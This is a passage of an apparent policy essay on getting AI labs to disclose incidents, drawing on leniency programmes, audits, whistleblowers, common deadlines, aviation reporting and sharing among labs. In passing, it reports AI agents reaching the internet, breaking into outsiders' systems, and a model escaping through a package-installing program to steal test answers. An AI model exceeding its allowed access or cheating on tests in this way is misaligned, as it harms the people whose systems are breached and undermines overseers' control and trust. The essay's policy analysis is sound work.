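Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, examined European cases from 1996 to 2014 and found that members of a cartel were no quicker to confess to it once the European Commission began investigating. But confessions came faster in other markets where one of those companies had also colluded. An investigation into one AI incident might similarly lead a lab to report others that the investigators hadn't asked about. OpenAI's later admissions about other accounts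 and websites somewhat resemble this, although its own review was also finding new incidents at the time.

### A discount for the first to report

Disclosing first often puts a company at a disadvantage. The carmaker that opened a cluster of recalls suffered a larger fall in its share price than those that followed, and in the four-lab example the treatment of the first lab was enough to stop the others from disclosing. A regulator could try to reverse this by giving the first lab to report the largest reduction in penalties.

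*Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) studies reduced fines for people who break the law together and then confess. Suppose two traders have shared inside information and each faces a fine of $100,000. If neither confesses, each has a 20% chance of getting caught. If one confesses, the evidence raises the other's chance to 60%. The authorities offer to charge the first to confess 15% of the fine and the second 95%.

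If a trader's partner stays silent, the trader can confess and pay $15,000 or keep quiet and expect to pay $20,000. If the partner is going to confess, a trader who races to confess first has an even chance of paying $15,000 or $95,000, which averages $55,000, while one who stays silent can expect to pay $60,000. Confessing is better in both cases, so both traders confess. This raises the penalty each can expect from $20,000, had both kept quiet, to $55,000, without any extra investigation.

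With smaller discounts, silence can also be an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on how much the two parties trust each other. *Ordered Leniency*, a laboratory experiment based on this model, found that participants reported promptly under both large and small discounts.

AI labs' incidents are usually separate, which changes the result. Suppose two labs face the same fines and discounts, but one lab's report reveals nothing about the other. The second lab's chance of getting caught stays at 20%, so it would pay 95% of the fine by reporting but an expected 20% by keeping quiet, and only the first lab reports. A discount that shrinks with each report could therefore start a cascade that ends after the first report.

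The race to report first works better when labs share a flaw. Anthropic's July report named the contractor Irregular, which gave outsiders a reason to look at Irregular's other customers. For unrelated incidents, a regulator could offer every lab the same large penalty reduction for reporting an incident before an outsider finds it, whatever its rivals have done.

A regulator can forgive only its own penalties, however. Cartel members that confess often become the easiest targets for private lawsuits, because they rarely appeal and the decision against them becomes final sooner. Lapenta describes several ways lawmakers have tried to limit this. In the United States, a company granted leniency pays its victims for the actual damage instead of three times that amount. The European Union usually holds such a company responsible only for the harm to its own customers and suppliers, and keeps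 its confession out of private damages cases.

Similar limits on damages could reassure a lab that mainly fears lawsuits, but they would also reduce compensation for the people whose systems its models broke into, who did nothing wrong. It seems fairer to keep the lab's disclosure out of court and let victims sue for full damages using other evidence.

### Protection for labs that search

Reducing penalties for reported incidents does nothing about the ones a lab never looked for. The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried to address this problem since the 1990s by waiving the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. A company that finds the violation some other way can get 75% off that part. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and the agency can still recover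 any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

Protection could make searching worthwhile for the lab in the earlier example. There was a 34% chance of an incident, searching cost 0.5, fixing the fault was worth 3 and reporting it cost 4, so a lab with a duty to report did better by not searching. If protection cut the cost of reporting to 1, the lab would expect to gain 0.34 × (3 − 1) − 0.5 = 0.18 by searching, so it would search, then fix and report any fault it found.

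The main objection to leniency is that a company might take more risks if it knows that confessing afterwards will reduce its penalty. Excluding repeat violations partly addresses this. Excluding serious harm is more of a problem for AI, because a lab can't know before it searches whether it will find a near miss or an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If the worst findings have no protection, fear of them may still deter the lab from searching.

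Protection also needs to cover outsiders who look for problems in AI systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend legal safe harbours for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. They want these safe harbours to be narrow enough that nobody escapes responsibility for real harm.

### Random audits

Audits increase the chance of getting caught, which is p in the reporting rule. If the regulator audits only labs that haven't reported, each report can also put pressure on the labs that remain. Suppose a regulator can audit two of ten labs a year, so each has a 20% chance of an audit. If four labs report incidents, the regulator picks its two audits from the other six, and their chance rises to 33%.

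A lab could abuse such an exemption by reporting something trivial to avoid an audit that would uncover something serious. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a fuller version of their model, where people can confess to a lesser offence than the one they committed. The authorities then have to keep investigating some people who confess to lesser offences, and punish false reports heavily.

If an audit misses half of all incidents, the expected penalty for hiding one also falls by half. When the regulator audits a fifth of labs, the chance of getting caught drops from 20% to 10%, and the fine needed to make the lab in the first example report rises from $25 million to $50 million.

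Current audits may miss a lot. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception by the company, and the paper says neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. It recommends the lowest level as a starting point for the industry and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of its authors work for groups that assess AI companies, so they have a professional interest in more audits, but the paper openly acknowledges how limited current audits are.

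### Employees who speak up

A lab's staff are there every day, unlike an auditor who visits occasionally. Some of OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet in May, nearly two months before the company disclosed anything. Suppose 20 employees know about an incident and each has an independent 2% chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one does is 33%. If better protection or a reward raised each person's chance to 4%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 56%.

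Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what encourages people to come forward. At least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and speaking up harmed the career prospects of roughly half.

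The cases come from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, so they can't show how many people kept quiet or whether a reward would have changed their minds. In Marinovic and Varas' model, whistleblowers investigate only for a reward and lose interest once concealment becomes rare. The cases offer some reassurance about this problem, because people with moral motives might keep watching anyway.

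Beri and Baker propose paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, as American financial regulators do. For a $1 million fine, that is $100,000 to $300,000, which is not much for a well-paid engineer who may never work at a leading lab again. A&O Shearman describes a newer US Justice Department scheme for antitrust cases, under which whistleblowers can receive a reward only if the fine is more than $1 million. On those terms, an employee who exposed a single first violation of the state AI laws would get nothing. Until fines are larger, protection from retaliation and a way to report anonymously would probably matter more than rewards.

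A lab that fears whistleblowers may tell fewer employees about its incidents, which would make the incidents harder to fix. Employees also can't report an incident that nobody has recognised, so nobody at Anthropic could have reported the April break-ins before someone read the transcripts.

### One deadline for every lab

When a flaw appears that several labs may share, a regulator could order all of them to search for it and publish what they find on the same day. No lab would have to go first, and none would gain by waiting. The labs also couldn't copy each other's explanations, which should make the earliest accounts less slanted if Aghamolla and colleagues' model of sequential reports is right.

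A common deadline also makes a lab's silence easier to interpret. Everyone would know that each lab had received the same question, much as investors knew that the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle* had asked every streetcar company for its earnings. Labs that found nothing would benefit because they could say so and state how many runs they had searched.

If a regulator had responded to Anthropic's report on 30 July by giving all of Irregular's customers three weeks to publish, Google's deadline would have been 20 August, about four weeks before it confirmed its break-ins to the press.

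A regulator can set the deadline only after someone reveals the flaw, so the deadline helps with the second and later disclosures but not the first. A short deadline can also produce poor reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if the deadline assumes a company has already found the root cause. Anthropic's July account shows that this risk is real, so the deadline could cover only the basic facts.

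### Confidential reporting in aviation

Pilots can report their own mistakes without telling the regulator that could punish them, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their reports go to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. NASA has no power over airlines, it can guarantee anonymity, and people who report get some protection from liability.

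The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot who broke a rule avoids the FAA's penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot filed the report within ten days. The system has received well over a million reports since 1976, which shows that people will use such a channel, but not how many of them would have kept quiet without it.

Wei and Heim mention another advantage of keeping the regulator out, which is that a regulator may not want many reports if they make its own supervision look bad. Aviation also has a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, that investigates accidents without regulating anyone. Companies are more willing to take part in its investigations because they get access to information about the incident.

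A similar system for AI would work best for near misses, which engineers could report without fear of a penalty. The summer's break-ins, which harmed outsiders, would be closer to the accidents that aviation's protection excludes.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation, because there are thousands of flights a day but only a handful of labs that train the most advanced models. If a report described a model that escaped through a package-installing program and stole test answers, readers would recognize OpenAI even if the report didn't name it. Aviation reports also come mainly from individuals, such as pilots, whose interests can differ from their employer's. A system that accepted reports only from labs would miss incidents that employees know about but labs would rather not mention.

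A central collection of reports would also attract attackers. For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 experts on reporting security incidents involving AI agents. The experts warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

### Sharing among labs

Labs can also share information directly with one another. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities such as hacking. The members may use what they learn only for safety and security.

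An incident like the Hugging Face attack seems to fit because it revealed a dangerous capability. A contractor's badly configured test machine fits less clearly, although it contributed to break-ins at three of the six member companies. The Forum reports that the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but the public lacks the details to check this.

Competition law limits what the members can do together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that fear of an antitrust case can discourage labs from cooperating even if the fear is unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination they allow. The two US antitrust agencies had joint guidelines recognising that cooperation between competitors can benefit consumers, but the guidelines stopped being their shared position in 2024.

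The danger depends on what the labs share or agree to do. Rivals learn little about prices or plans from a technical description of a flaw, whereas an agreement to delay new models until everyone has fixed the flaw would restrict what the labs sell. An incident report that revealed when an unreleased model was due would fall in between. Felstead suggests clearer guidance or new legislation. The Forum has built legal and technical safeguards, and keeping the agreement narrow probably also helps.

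Labs may also be tempted to learn from others' incidents without sharing their own. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers who contribute safety information should receive it. In the two-lab game, a silent lab gained 2 partly by learning from its rival's report, and this rule would remove that part of the gain. But it could also leave a flaw unfixed at a lab that refused to take part, and that lab's models could then harm people. An exception for urgent flaws would avoid this but weaken the incentive to contribute.

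### A quieter way to comply

In the cascade example, an expected penalty of 0.10 for hiding an incident lowered the second lab's disclosure threshold from 0.56 to 0.47, which raised the share of incidents that labs disclosed to the public from 44% to 53%. Confidential channels could instead reduce public disclosure by giving labs another way to satisfy the authorities.

If a lab can avoid the penalty by reporting confidentially, at a cost below 0.10, the penalty no longer gives it a reason to tell the public, and the public threshold returns to 0.56. Labs worth between 0.47 and 0.56, which would have disclosed publicly, report confidentially instead, as do labs worth less than 0.47, which would have stayed silent. Officials then learn of every incident, but the public learns of only 44%.

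Confidential reporting probably helps prevent future break-ins, because officials hear about the worst incidents, which labs would otherwise have hidden. But it is bad for customers choosing between labs, and for victims if nobody tells them. A confidential system should therefore require a lab to notify anyone its models have harmed.

The Forum argues that sharing information with rival labs should not trigger a duty to report to the authorities, because labs would then share less. That is reasonable for near misses. For serious incidents, it would be safer to keep the two separate, so that telling rivals neither creates a duty to tell the authorities nor satisfies one.

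Confidentiality can also be temporary. Competition authorities usually treat information in a cartel case as historical after some years and no longer protect it by default. An AI regulator could keep a report secret while other labs fix the flaw, then publish it after a fixed period. Labs that knew the date in advance would have less to gain from reporting confidentially, and some might publish early to give their own account first.

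### Which instruments suit which silence

A lab can have several reasons for silence at once, and an instrument that removes one may leave the others.

| Why the lab is silent | What could help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It has not looked for incidents | Protection for self-audits, outside audits | Searches miss unfamiliar incidents |
| Staff know, but the news goes no further | Whistleblower protection and anonymous reporting | Staff may not recognise what they have seen |
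| It does not expect to get caught | Random audits, whistleblower rewards | The lab may tell fewer of its staff |
| It fears penalties or lawsuits | Leniency, limits on using reports in court | Leniency has little effect if detection is unlikely |
| It fears helping rivals or attackers | Confidential reports, limited sharing among labs | Customers learn less |
| It does not want to go first | A common deadline, a discount for the first to report | Someone must reveal the flaw before a deadline can start |
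| It has no incidents but cannot prove it | Audits that publish what they searched | Auditors may depend on the lab's own records |

Detection deserves priority, because leniency and confidential channels both work partly by offering an escape from something worse.

The summer's cases would have needed different policy tools. Anthropic had not searched its records, so an audit or protection for self-audits might have uncovered its break-ins sooner. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs that its leaders did not understand, so a channel to outside experts might have helped. Google already knew about its break-ins and probably faced no fine that a regulator could have waived, so a reporting deadline for every lab would have been more likely than leniency to make it report.
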